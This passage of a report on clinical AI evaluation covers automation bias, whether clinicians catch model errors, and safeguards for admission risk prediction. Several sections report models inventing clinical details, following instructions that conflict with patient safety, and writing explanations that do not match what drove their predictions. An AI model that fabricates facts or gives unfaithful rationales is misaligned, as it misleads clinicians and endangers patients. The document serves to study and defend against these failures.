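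The clinician can define the right response using the labels in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), where a model compares each claim with a reference summary and marks it as supported, contradicted or not addressed. Even a plausible claim counts as "not addressed" if the reference doesn't mention it. The labels also account for certainty, so "pneumonia" contradicts "possible pneumonia". This is sensible for admission notes, where many diagnoses are still only suspicions.

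The results should separate four kinds of error. A model can miss a conflict, report one that doesn't exist, report a real one but still base its prediction on one side of it, or withhold a prediction that the conflict doesn't affect. If the model reports the warfarin conflict but gives only a 2% risk of bleeding, it has made the third kind of error, which a simple count of reported conflicts would record as a success.

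Needless abstentions should be counted separately because a model could avoid missing any conflicts by never answering. *From Sentiment to Signal* recommends that models either give less weight to heavily copied notes or abstain on them, and that researchers report the abstention rate as a main result. The threshold for abstaining matters because about half of all words are copied. A model that abstained whenever it found copied text would make hardly any predictions, even for patients whose copied history is still correct.

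## Whether clinicians notice the errors

Even a model that does well on all these tests will make some errors, and hospitals usually rely on a clinician to catch them. To do so, the clinician needs time to check the output and some sign that it is wrong.

### What a clinician can check at admission

Suppose a model summarises the invented patient's record and predicts the risk of death, and that its output contains four errors.

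| Error in the output | How the doctor could find it |
|---|---|
| Temperature of 38.1°C instead of 40.6°C | Look at the vital signs in the note |
| An invented history of stroke | Search the record and find no stroke |
| No mention of the splenectomy | Read the whole surgical history without any hint to do so |
| A 4% risk of death | Make a separate estimate, since the record doesn't contain the answer |

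A summary that omits a splenectomy reads as smoothly as one that includes it, so a doctor would have to read everything the model read to be sure that nothing is missing. At 30 seconds each, the 400 earlier notes of a typical patient in the BRIE benchmark would take 3 hours and 20 minutes to read, longer than it usually takes to admit a patient. Omissions are also common, as Kornblith found in GPT-4's emergency summaries.

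Editing a draft can even make it less complete. Six emergency physicians in South Korea wrote 300 discharge notes from scratch and another 300 by editing a language model's drafts. According to JUCM, an urgent care journal, the edited notes scored 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.03 for the notes written from scratch and 4.34 for the unedited drafts. The physicians apparently deleted more useful information from the drafts than they added. Their median writing time with a draft was 32 seconds, which is enough to read a short note but not to search a chart.

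### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research and describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured the bias in 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

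Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment used images instead of notes, but doctors on a ward could come to trust a reliable language model in the same way, since they may see dozens of correct outputs before the first dangerous one.

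Clinicians may be especially prone to automation bias when they use outcome predictions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. A doctor has no way to verify a patient's risk of death, unlike a temperature reading.

A doctor who agrees with a model's wrong answer might have made the same mistake alone, so agreement isn't always automation bias. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without a model's help. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses, and the pathologists' final diagnosis matched the model's wrong one in 93 of those 120. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the model, so only 12 had changed from right to wrong.

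Those 12 are still a substantial share of the diagnoses that the pathologists got right without help. There were at most 39 of these among the 120 (the 12, plus the 27 that didn't match the model), so the pathologists gave up at least 31% of them.

### A trial of deliberately wrong advice

The 2025 trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether physicians notice a language model's errors. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical references. A random half of the physicians received the original recommendations, and the rest received versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

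| | Original advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The averages cover all six cases, including the three with correct advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the reasoning score for those cases fell by about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on the physicians who read the wrong advice was therefore probably even larger.

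The results show that the physicians often failed to compensate for the model's errors. Because the trial had no group without AI advice, it does not show how much worse they did than they would have done alone. Some of the difference between the groups may be the benefit of correct advice, which the second group missed in three cases. The cases were also fictitious, and the physicians had 12 and a half minutes for each, with no other patients waiting.

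*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* comes closer to hospital admission because it used real admission records. Physicians first diagnosed rare blood diseases alone, then saw a model's answer and tried again. When the model's answer was biased, their diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse. The odds ratio for this effect was 46, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to 5,868, so only the direction is informative. An unchanged diagnosis also does not necessarily mean the model did harm, since bad advice gives a physician no reason to improve a diagnosis.

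### The Kenyan clinics

The best evidence from routine care comes from 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, so the patients were mostly much less ill than hospital inpatients. The staff were mainly clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not doctors. They could click a button to send a patient's data to GPT-4o and get advice on diagnosis and treatment.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024:

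| Finding | Consultations |
|---|---|
| Safety concern in the clinician's first notes | 547 (37%) |
| Harmful recommendation from the model | 115 (7.8%) |
| Harmful recommendation in the final record | 67 (4.6%) |
| Risk in the first notes reduced after the advice | 118 (8.0%) |
| No change to the record because of the advice | 917 (62%) |

Clinicians had fully adopted 25 of the 67 harmful recommendations in the final record and partly adopted the other 42. The paper's abstract describes the risk as "fully mitigated" in all 118 consultations, but the detailed results list it as fully mitigated in 67 and partly mitigated in 51.

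Some of the model's errors were misreadings that would matter in admission notes. It expanded "FGC" to "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It also called an oxygen saturation of 95% abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. In other cases, it reported that patients had no signs of dehydration when their notes didn't mention hydration.

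Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice and only 22% of the beneficial advice, but the two percentages aren't quite comparable. When the researchers rechecked the most serious cases, they found that many were judgement calls, and that in most the model had left something out or endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could "follow" that kind of advice by doing nothing, whereas following beneficial advice usually meant changing the plan. Clinicians who left most of their notes unchanged would produce the same pattern, so it doesn't show that they preferred bad advice.

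When the reviewers followed up, they found no patients injured by the harmful advice. They also found 362 consultations in which the model gave helpful guidance but the clinician kept to a potentially harmful plan. Doctors in high-income countries miss good advice too. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with access to a language model scored 76% on written cases, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

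A later randomised trial in the same clinics tested whether the tool affected patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it, and the adjusted difference was not significant. Independent reviewers attributed none of the serious adverse events to the tool, but the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

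By the time of this trial, the tool displayed its advice automatically, with a red alert when it classified the clinician's notes as having a serious problem. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 195 of the alerts fully and 573 partly, and ignored 232. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases. Since nearly all the alerts were sound, most of the unjustified responses must have been failures to act fully on good advice. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so clinicians had no extra time to consider the advice.

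### Discharge documents for children

Clinicians notice some kinds of error much more easily than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial, posted on medRxiv in October 2026, in a paediatric emergency department. The clinicians were preparing discharge documents, so they already knew how each visit had gone. They prepared 59 documents in the usual way and 58 from drafts by an open-weight language model run on the hospital's own computers.

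| Error in the model's drafts | Corrected | Left in the document |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 18 of 22 (82%) | 4 |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 6 of 22 (27%) | 16 |

With so few errors, the true rates could be anywhere from about 60 to 95% for the additions and 11 to 50% for the abbreviations. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference is probably real.

A likely reason is that an unsupported addition looks new to the clinician who saw the patient, while a wrongly expanded abbreviation replaces something that is in the note. In the invented patient's history, for example, "PE 2019" could mean a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). If the model expanded it to "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung), the phrase would still look plausible, but the summary would omit the likely reason for the warfarin.

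Reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancies in the 117 final records. This is reassuring about discharge from a children's emergency department, but only 58 of the records were AI-assisted, so the true rate of such discrepancies with AI assistance could still be as high as about 5%. Families in the two groups understood the documents equally well.

### Whether explanations help

Many systems show an explanation with a prediction so that clinicians can judge whether to trust it. The explanation can reveal a fault only if it describes how the model produced the prediction.

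*Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's explanations of predictions with the inputs that had most influenced those predictions. A conventional model predicted death in hospital from structured data on the first 24 hours of intensive care, with an AUROC of 0.855. A small language model then received the patient's data and the predicted risk, and wrote an explanation. It had no information about how the first model worked, so its explanation could only be a guess.

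The researchers used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input raised or lowered a prediction, to find the three most influential inputs for each patient. They scored each explanation by its overlap with them:

overlap = factors on both lists / all different factors on either list

If an explanation names three factors and one of them is among the top three, the overlap is 1/5, or 0.2. The average over 14 patients was 0.17, and half the explanations had no overlap. A second version worked in four steps, one of which applied clinical guidelines. It scored 0.76 for referring to guidelines, compared with 0.14 for the first version, but its overlap was 0.08. Its explanations may therefore look more convincing to a doctor while being no closer to the model's real reasons.

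This study was very small and used automated scores, and no clinicians read the explanations. It still suggests a way that doctors could be misled. With the invented patient, a model could ignore the temperature while a separately written explanation named the fever as a main reason for the predicted risk. The doctor would then wrongly believe that the prediction took the fever into account.

Links to source text seem more promising because the doctor can read the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested such links with 46 physicians, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin diseases. After answering each question, the physicians saw the model's answer with passages from guidelines or a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then change their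 own answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Whether they changed their minds depended heavily on the passages:

| Situation | A passage seemed to support the model | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

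When the model was wrong, no passage can really have supported its answer, but a passage could still be about the right disease or drug. That was apparently enough to persuade many physicians. However, Chanda and colleagues did not assign the passages at random, so passages may have seemed supportive mainly on harder questions, where physicians were already less sure of their own answers. The second row also covers only 48 decisions.

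The study required physicians to judge every passage, which a busy doctor may not do. Links lead only to the sources of what the model wrote, so they would not direct the doctor to the splenectomy the model left out.

The format of an explanation also affects diagnostic accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without help or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no help. A single diagnosis with little or no explanation raised it by 5.0 points and a list of five possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither increase was statistically significant.

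The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find the model's errors, but their detailed results offer limited support for this. Radiologists accepted 30.4% of wrong diagnoses when GPT-4 gave step-by-step reasoning, about the same as the 25.0 to 30.6% they accepted when it gave a single diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often with step-by-step reasoning (80% of cases, compared with 75%), which probably accounts for some of the benefit. Radiologists accepted errors most often when GPT-4 gave a list of possible diagnoses. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they accepted it 63 to 80% of the time, although a list is supposed to encourage doctors to consider alternatives.

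Other studies found that explanations did not protect clinicians from a model's errors. In the study of rare blood diseases, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of biased answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an earlier randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and visual explanations did not prevent this.

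### The case for relying on review

Supporters of clinician review can cite good overall results. In Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries?*, 12 doctors assessed summaries of 1,294 real hospital stays without knowing which ones GPT-4o-mini had written. They approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports a low potential for harm in a ten-week pilot in which 11 Stanford hospital doctors used AI-written summaries. The Kenyan trial found no sign of harm, and the physicians in the dermatology study corrected almost five times as many answers as they made worse.

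Clinicians also make many mistakes without AI. In Kenya, reviewers had safety concerns about 37% of the clinicians' first notes but found harmful recommendations in only 7.8% of the model's outputs. Requiring review to catch every error would hold the model to a higher standard than ordinary care meets.

These are good arguments for using a model to draft documents or give general advice when clinicians review its output. They don't show that clinicians will catch a particular kind of error. In the Imperial study, any mistake that the doctors overlooked would have counted in the summary's favour. A low rate of harm can also mean that the model made few dangerous errors, or that clinicians paid little attention to it. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, a pilot in a hospital emergency department, found that the system was safe but clinicians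 used it less and less over four weeks.

The case for measuring how well review works before relying on it is stronger for outcome prediction at admission, because none of these studies tested whether doctors notice when a predicted risk of death doesn't account for a fever or a splenectomy. The results on abbreviations and wrong advice show that doctors can miss most errors of one kind, even with training, so a hospital that counts on review to catch such errors needs evidence that its own staff catch them.

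### Measuring how many errors clinicians catch

A hospital can measure how often clinicians catch the model's errors in routine work by saving the model's unedited output. Independent reviewers compare this output with the full chart, list the errors, and check which ones remain in the signed record. The share that clinicians corrected is the catch rate, which the hospital should calculate separately for misread values, invented facts, omissions and wrong abbreviations.

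Counting edits does not measure whether clinicians notice errors. Clinicians in the paediatric trial edited 48 of the 58 drafts but left 16 of the 22 wrong abbreviations. The hospital also needs a comparison with records that clinicians wrote without the model. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital, compared unedited drafts, edited drafts and documents that clinicians wrote alone.

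This method works for statements in a document but less well for predictions, because the record usually doesn't show whether a predicted risk influenced the clinician. It also finds few examples of rare errors, and the reviewers may miss the same omissions as the clinicians.

The second method is a simulation with planted errors, which puts no patients at risk. Clinicians read admission notes and give their own estimate of the risk and their plan, such as a ward bed or intensive care. They then see the model's output and can change both. Some outputs are correct, and others contain one known error, such as a low risk of death for the invented patient. The judgements before and after separate automation bias from errors that the clinician would have made anyway:

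| Clinician before | Model | Clinician after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Resisted the error |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Gave up a right answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Would have been wrong anyway |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Benefited from the model |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Ignored good advice |

Clinicians who commit to an answer before seeing the prediction may be harder to mislead than they would be on a ward, where they might see it before forming a view. The hospital can test this by showing some clinicians the prediction from the start. Including a group that never sees any predictions would let the hospital measure how clinicians do alone, which the trial in Pakistan could not measure.

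The planted errors should also be about as rare as real ones. In the Pakistan study, half the cases given to one group contained an error, and clinicians who see that many may become suspicious. But rare errors require a large simulation. At an error rate of 5%, 40 clinicians would have to read 50 outputs each to encounter 100 errors. If they caught 27 of them, the true detection rate would probably be between 19% and 37%, a much narrower range than the paediatric trial could give for abbreviations.

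The number of errors left after review depends on the share that clinicians catch. If 50 of every 1,000 outputs contain an error, clinicians who catch 82% of the errors will leave 9 in the records, while clinicians who catch 27% will leave about 36. Hospitals most need automatic checks for the kinds of errors that clinicians catch least often.

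## Safeguards before and during hospital use

A hospital can put automatic checks around a model, but each check covers only some of the steps between the record and the prediction. For example, a check that catches a misread temperature will not catch a missed splenectomy. Ordinary software can do much of the checking. Unlike a language model, it always gives the same output for the same input, and staff can test every threshold it uses.

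### Vital signs as structured values

The simplest protection against misread vital signs is to have software copy the latest readings from the vital-signs table to the top of the model's input, so the model doesn't have to find them in the text. The software includes each reading's full name, unit and time, as in "systolic blood pressure 88 mmHg at 15:20". Putting the readings first also keeps them within an encoder model's 512-token limit, though such a model would need training on notes in the same format.

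Using structured data instead of note-style text helps small models most, and hospitals can run these models on their own computers. When Nguyen and colleagues asked models to find a single reading, Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode found it every time in structured data but only 87.92% of the time in note-style text. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 99.58% to 96.25%, and GPT-5 fell by just over one percentage point.

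Structured values can still be wrong, for example if a nurse typed a temperature of 105.1 as 101.5. A model can also receive the right temperature and give it no weight in the prediction.

### Scores calculated in software

A language model that calculates a clinical score from memory can leave out a rule or add up the points wrongly. Zhong and colleagues had a small model extract the inputs from the note and left the rest to software, which gave the right answer to 86.73% of questions. Without the software, the same model answered 62.73% correctly after seeing one worked example, and 69.46% after the researchers trained it for the task.

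One of the remaining errors involved the HEART score, which estimates risk in patients with chest pain. The model did not infer high cholesterol from the patient's use of atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, so the score was 4 instead of 5. Another error was in the software, which searched for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", mixed up the two steroids and gave an equivalent dose of 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. The researchers had tested each calculator on eight randomly chosen examples, too few to guarantee finding such a fault.

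Official code can also contain errors. Krohn-Grimberghe found criteria missing from a benchmark's versions of SIRS and SOFA, two scores doctors use when they suspect sepsis. NEWS2 is simple enough for a programmer to write by hand and test on both sides of every threshold, such as at heart rates of 110 and 111.

The software should run for every patient, not only when the model calls it. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) tested 23 models on 118 tasks that required getting patient data from a database and using calculators. Claude Opus 4.5 reached a calculation accuracy of 33.92%, and the models' errors included not using the tools. Newer models may do better, but running the software automatically prevents them from skipping it.

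### An early warning score beside the model

Running NEWS2 alongside the model can reveal predictions that are too low for patients with dangerous vital signs. The hospital first needs to know how often its past patients with high scores died. If 15% of those who scored 7 or more died, the software could alert a clinician whenever the model predicts less than half that risk for such a patient. A prediction of 4% for the invented patient, who scores 13, would trigger the alert. Comparing the prediction with the average for all patients would not work, because 4% looks high in a hospital where only 2% of patients die.

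Only a low predicted risk with a high NEWS2 score should trigger this alert. A high predicted risk with a low score is often right, as when a patient with advanced cancer has normal vital signs. The model should also never be able to cancel an urgent review triggered by NEWS2.

A Danish study supports using a simple score as the reference. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) summarises its results from more than two million encounters at 15 hospitals. The researchers compared how well death within 24 hours was predicted by the original version of NEWS and by a conventional machine-learning model that also used laboratory values and medical history. Across all patients, the model correctly identified at most 1.9 more deaths per 10,000 patients than NEWS did. Among patients with a NEWS score of 7 or more, it identified 78.1 more per 10,000.

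A model can therefore add useful information about patients who already have high NEWS2 scores, but a falsely low prediction is also most dangerous for these patients. The study did not test whether sending disagreements to a clinician improves care. The arrangement also can't reveal a missed splenectomy or a bleeding risk, because NEWS2 includes neither.

### Notes against medication and laboratory tables

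Comparing the note with the hospital's tables of drugs and test results can catch outdated text and contradictions. Software or a language model extracts each drug and test result from the note, finds the entry for that time in the tables, and marks the statement as confirmed, contradicted or not found. Hospitals should not rely on a model to detect these problems unprompted. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the researcher Eyal Klang warns that a fabricated recommendation in a discharge note "can slip through" and a model may repeat it as standard care. Klang's team recommends checks against external evidence before hospitals build AI into clinical tools.

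Even the best system Kwon and colleagues tested made many errors, so these checks will miss conflicts and raise false alarms. A hospital can reduce false alarms by ignoring differences of an hour and interrupting staff only for conflicts that could change treatment, such as one about an anticoagulant. The tables also don't show which drugs the patient takes at home.

### A source passage for each risk factor

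A model should have to quote the words in the note that support each risk factor it lists, and software can then check that the note contains those exact words. This catches an invented risk factor, such as a stroke the note never mentions, because the model has nothing to quote. The display should keep the note's original wording, including abbreviations, so that a doctor sees "PE 2019" and not only the model's expansion of it.

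An exact match proves that the quoted words are in the note, but not that the model interpreted them correctly. The quotation has to include the whole sentence, because "stroke" could otherwise be quoted from "No history of stroke". Chanda and colleagues found that doctors can also be too easily persuaded by a passage on the right subject.

A quotation also does not show that the model used the quoted fact in its prediction. For this reason, *GLoC-EHR* (2026), which describes a system that cites events in the record, evaluates the evidence separately from the predictions. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) tested two small reasoning models and found a pattern consistent with explanations written to fit an answer the model had already reached.

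*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) concludes that the ten models it tested were not just matching superficial patterns. It scored their diagnoses and reasoning against those of an expert panel, and the diagnosis and reasoning scores differed by less than 3 points in all 3,033 case-model pairs. But a model that guessed the right diagnosis first could still write good reasoning for it afterwards, so the close match doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

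This check can't find a risk factor that the model omits. To catch omissions, the hospital needs a fixed list of facts that are dangerous to miss, such as a removed spleen, an anticoagulant or a weakened immune system. For each item, the model must output a quotation or "not recorded". Using a list is promising because naming the risk factor in the prompt worked well in Goodman and colleagues' study of nursing-home residence. The model can still omit a fact that isn't on the list.

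### Abstaining on unresolved conflicts

If entries in the record conflict and no table resolves the conflict, the system should withhold the affected prediction or give a separate figure for each possibility. A fixed rule in the software is safer than an instruction to the model, since Qiao and colleagues found that such an instruction made little difference, while training on unsupported questions helped a great deal. The rule needs a list of which facts affect which predictions, because otherwise a conflict over warfarin could also block the estimate of the risk of death.

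A rule can only act on conflicts that an earlier check has found. It also creates work, because someone has to resolve each one.

### Two remedies that work by prompting

Changing the prompt is the cheapest remedy, and asking for step-by-step reasoning is a popular choice. On clinical text it often makes the answers worse. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, from 2025, compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning for 95 models on 87 tasks. Reasoning lowered the average score of 82 models (86.3%). These are some of the results, out of 100:

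| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.9 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 34.1 | 36.2 |

The last row is one of the 13 exceptions, none of which gained more than 2.2 points. In the four models the researchers examined more closely, the loss was greatest where the reasoning was longest, even compared with direct answers to the same questions. The reasoning in wrong answers contained unusually many numbers, units and abbreviations, which are common in vital signs.

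The study included many tasks other than prediction, such as extracting disease names, where long reasoning adds little. Some models may also have lost points because their answers no longer had the required format. The study therefore doesn't show that reasoning harms outcome prediction. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 diagnosed more cases correctly with reasoning. Many newer models reason before they answer anyway. A hospital should use its own notes to test prompts with and without reasoning.

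More reasoning also did not solve models' difficulty with questions that need several steps. Basu (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, tested models on 301 questions that clinicians had asked about patient records. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 30.6% correctly when the answer was a single fact and 17.6% when it had to combine at least four parts of the record. GPT-5.4 fell from 37.8% to 23.5%. Letting Claude reason for longer did not significantly reduce its drop. The scores were low partly because the test cut each record to 8,000 characters, which removed some answers. But this affected the single-fact questions most, so it can't explain why the models did worse on the harder ones. The results favour giving the model small, separate tasks and using software to combine the answers where possible.

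The evidence for safety reminders is better. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports on research led by Mount Sinai and published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026. The researchers gave 20 open-weight models instructions that conflicted with a patient's safety and had them choose between safe and potentially harmful actions. Some prompts included a short reminder to verify such instructions or refer them to someone else.

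The reminders lowered the share of potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. The study used 601 cases, 100 derived from MIMIC-IV and the rest synthetic, and repeated them under different conditions to collect more than ten million answers. When the researchers ran the same prompt ten times, all ten answers fell into the same category in only 80.4% of the sets.

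A reminder is worth including because it takes almost no effort to add, but one choice in ten was still potentially harmful with it. The study also tested whether models follow unsafe instructions, but admission notes rarely contain these, and overlooking a fever is a different kind of error. *Multi model assurance analysis*, an earlier study in the same journal, is more relevant to false statements in a record. It tested models with prompts meant to make them produce false clinical details. Adding a cautionary prompt reduced how often they did so from 66% to 44% overall, and from 53% to 23% for GPT-4o.

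### Four stages of deployment

A hospital should set its limits before each stage, because it is tempting to excuse a bad result after months of work.

| Stage | What to record | What should stop the process |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test on local notes | AUROC, calibration and the results of each failure test, with NEWS2 and a conventional model for comparison | The model is no better than the simpler tools, or its predicted risk falls when vital signs clearly worsen |
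| Silent trial | The same measures on live patients, missing inputs, flags per day and the time of each prediction | Results are clearly worse than before, predictions come too late, or staff could not handle the flags |
| Limited use on a few wards | Errors that clinicians catch, actions after each flag, time to treatment, and outcomes in a comparison group | A low prediction delays care for a very sick patient, or the comparison group does better |
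| Continued monitoring | Monthly calibration by department, ignored flags, and changes to the model or note templates | Calibration moves outside the limits, or an updated model fails an earlier test |

In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients' data but clinicians don't see its output. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* (Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues, 2020) describes an example from Duke University Health System. The model predicted death in hospital from structured data available at admission, including vital signs, laboratory results and medications, but did not use notes.

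One model, trained on 43,180 hospital stays from 2014 and 2015, had an AUROC of 0.87 on held-out stays from the same period and between 0.84 and 0.89 on later stays at three hospitals. It then ran silently at one hospital for two months in 2019, covering 5,273 stays, with an AUROC of 0.86.

The model's AUROC barely changed between the earlier data and the silent trial, but the death rate fell from 3.0% to 1.6%. If the hospital had set the model to catch 60% of deaths, the share of flagged patients who died would have fallen from 12% to 8.5%. The lower death rate is enough to explain this drop. Catching 50 of the trial's 84 deaths would have taken about 590 flags, or roughly ten a day.

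The trial also showed that predictions came 5 to 29 hours after admission, because the model ran at 5 a.m. on data from the previous day. The prediction for the invented patient, admitted at 15:20, would have come 13 hours and 40 minutes later. That may be soon enough to plan a conversation about the goals of care, one of the uses the Duke clinicians had in mind, but it is far too late to help choose between a ward and intensive care.

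Silent trials are too small to find rare failures. If one patient in 1,000 has an extreme fever, the Duke trial would have included about five such patients, so the hospital still has to run counterfactual tests on edited notes.

A silent trial also cannot show that patients benefit, because nobody acts on the predictions. Patients benefit only if a correct warning comes in time, staff respond to it, and the response helps. The alerts Xi describes called the emergency team automatically, so they did not depend on a busy doctor noticing a number on a screen. The team had more call-outs with the alerts in place, which may help explain why fewer inpatients died.

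A single hospital would find it hard to prove that a model benefits patients. Suppose that 2% of patients die and that a model prevents two deaths per 10,000 patients, slightly more than the extra deaths the Danish model identified. A randomised trial would need nearly eight million patients in each group to detect this difference reliably. During limited use, a hospital can more realistically measure how soon high-risk patients receive antibiotics or a critical care review, comparing wards randomly assigned to use the model with wards assigned not to. Faster treatment is weaker evidence of benefit than fewer deaths, but if treatment does not become faster, the hospital has a good reason to stop using the model.

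Once staff act on the predictions, successful treatment can make correct warnings look like false alarms, as it can with NEWS2. The hospital should record what staff did after each flag and check calibration separately for patients whose care did not change. If the model fails a check, the hospital should go back to running it silently until someone finds the cause.

### American and European rules

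In the United States, the rules depend on what the software is for. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the Food and Drug Administration issued in January, explains when software for clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device. It is not binding, but it shows how the agency reads the law. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements.
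2. It works with medical information about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a clinician's decision with recommendations and does not give a specific diagnosis or order.
4. It lets the clinician review the basis for each recommendation independently.

The FDA generally does not count one set of vital signs in a note as a pattern, but it does count hourly readings. It acknowledges a continuum between the two, so it is less clear whether readings from the ambulance, triage and admission in one note would count.

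The fourth criterion is the hardest to meet for predictions about very sick patients. The agency considers that software for urgent decisions can't meet it, because clinicians probably won't have time to review the reasons for its output. It therefore treats sepsis alarms as devices, along with software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care. A model that helped decide whether the invented patient went straight to intensive care would probably count as a device too, and its developer would usually need the agency's authorisation before selling it.

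The FDA regulates less urgent predictions more lightly. Under the previous guidance, a risk score for a specific disease failed the third criterion, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). The new version lists several risk scores for which the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. One estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, and another suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values for a clinician to review. The same language model could therefore be exempt in practice when it suggests diagnoses but regulated when it predicts death. A length-of-stay estimate used only to plan beds probably counts as administrative software, which American law exempts separately.

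The agency recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by listing the inputs, describing in plain language how they built and tested the software, and showing clinicians any missing, corrupted or unexpected values. A system that reported the conflict over warfarin and any missing temperature would largely meet the last recommendation.

The European Union has no equivalent exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. Its Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software intended for diagnosis, prediction or prognosis. Software that doctors use to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A model that predicts death at admission could plausibly be in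 either higher class. Hospitals that build a model for their own patients can follow lighter rules, but they have to explain why no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI devices that need this independent assessment as high-risk. It adds requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, which were originally due to apply from August 2027. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these requirements and relaxing parts of the device rules, so a hospital has to check which requirements apply when it buys or updates a model.

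### The invented patient and the full set of checks

Suppose a hospital has installed all the checks and the model makes these errors with the invented patient:

| Error | Check that catches it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 38.1°C instead of 40.6°C | Structured vital signs | The display shows 40.6°C from the table |
| NEWS2 total of 10 instead of 13 | Score calculated in software | The software's total replaces the model's |
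| 4% risk of death | Comparison with NEWS2 | A clinician reviews the patient and the prediction |
| Invented history of stroke | Source passage | The software removes the claim |
| Alcohol dependence, from "abstinent from alcohol" | Source passage, if the doctor reads it | The doctor asks about past drinking |
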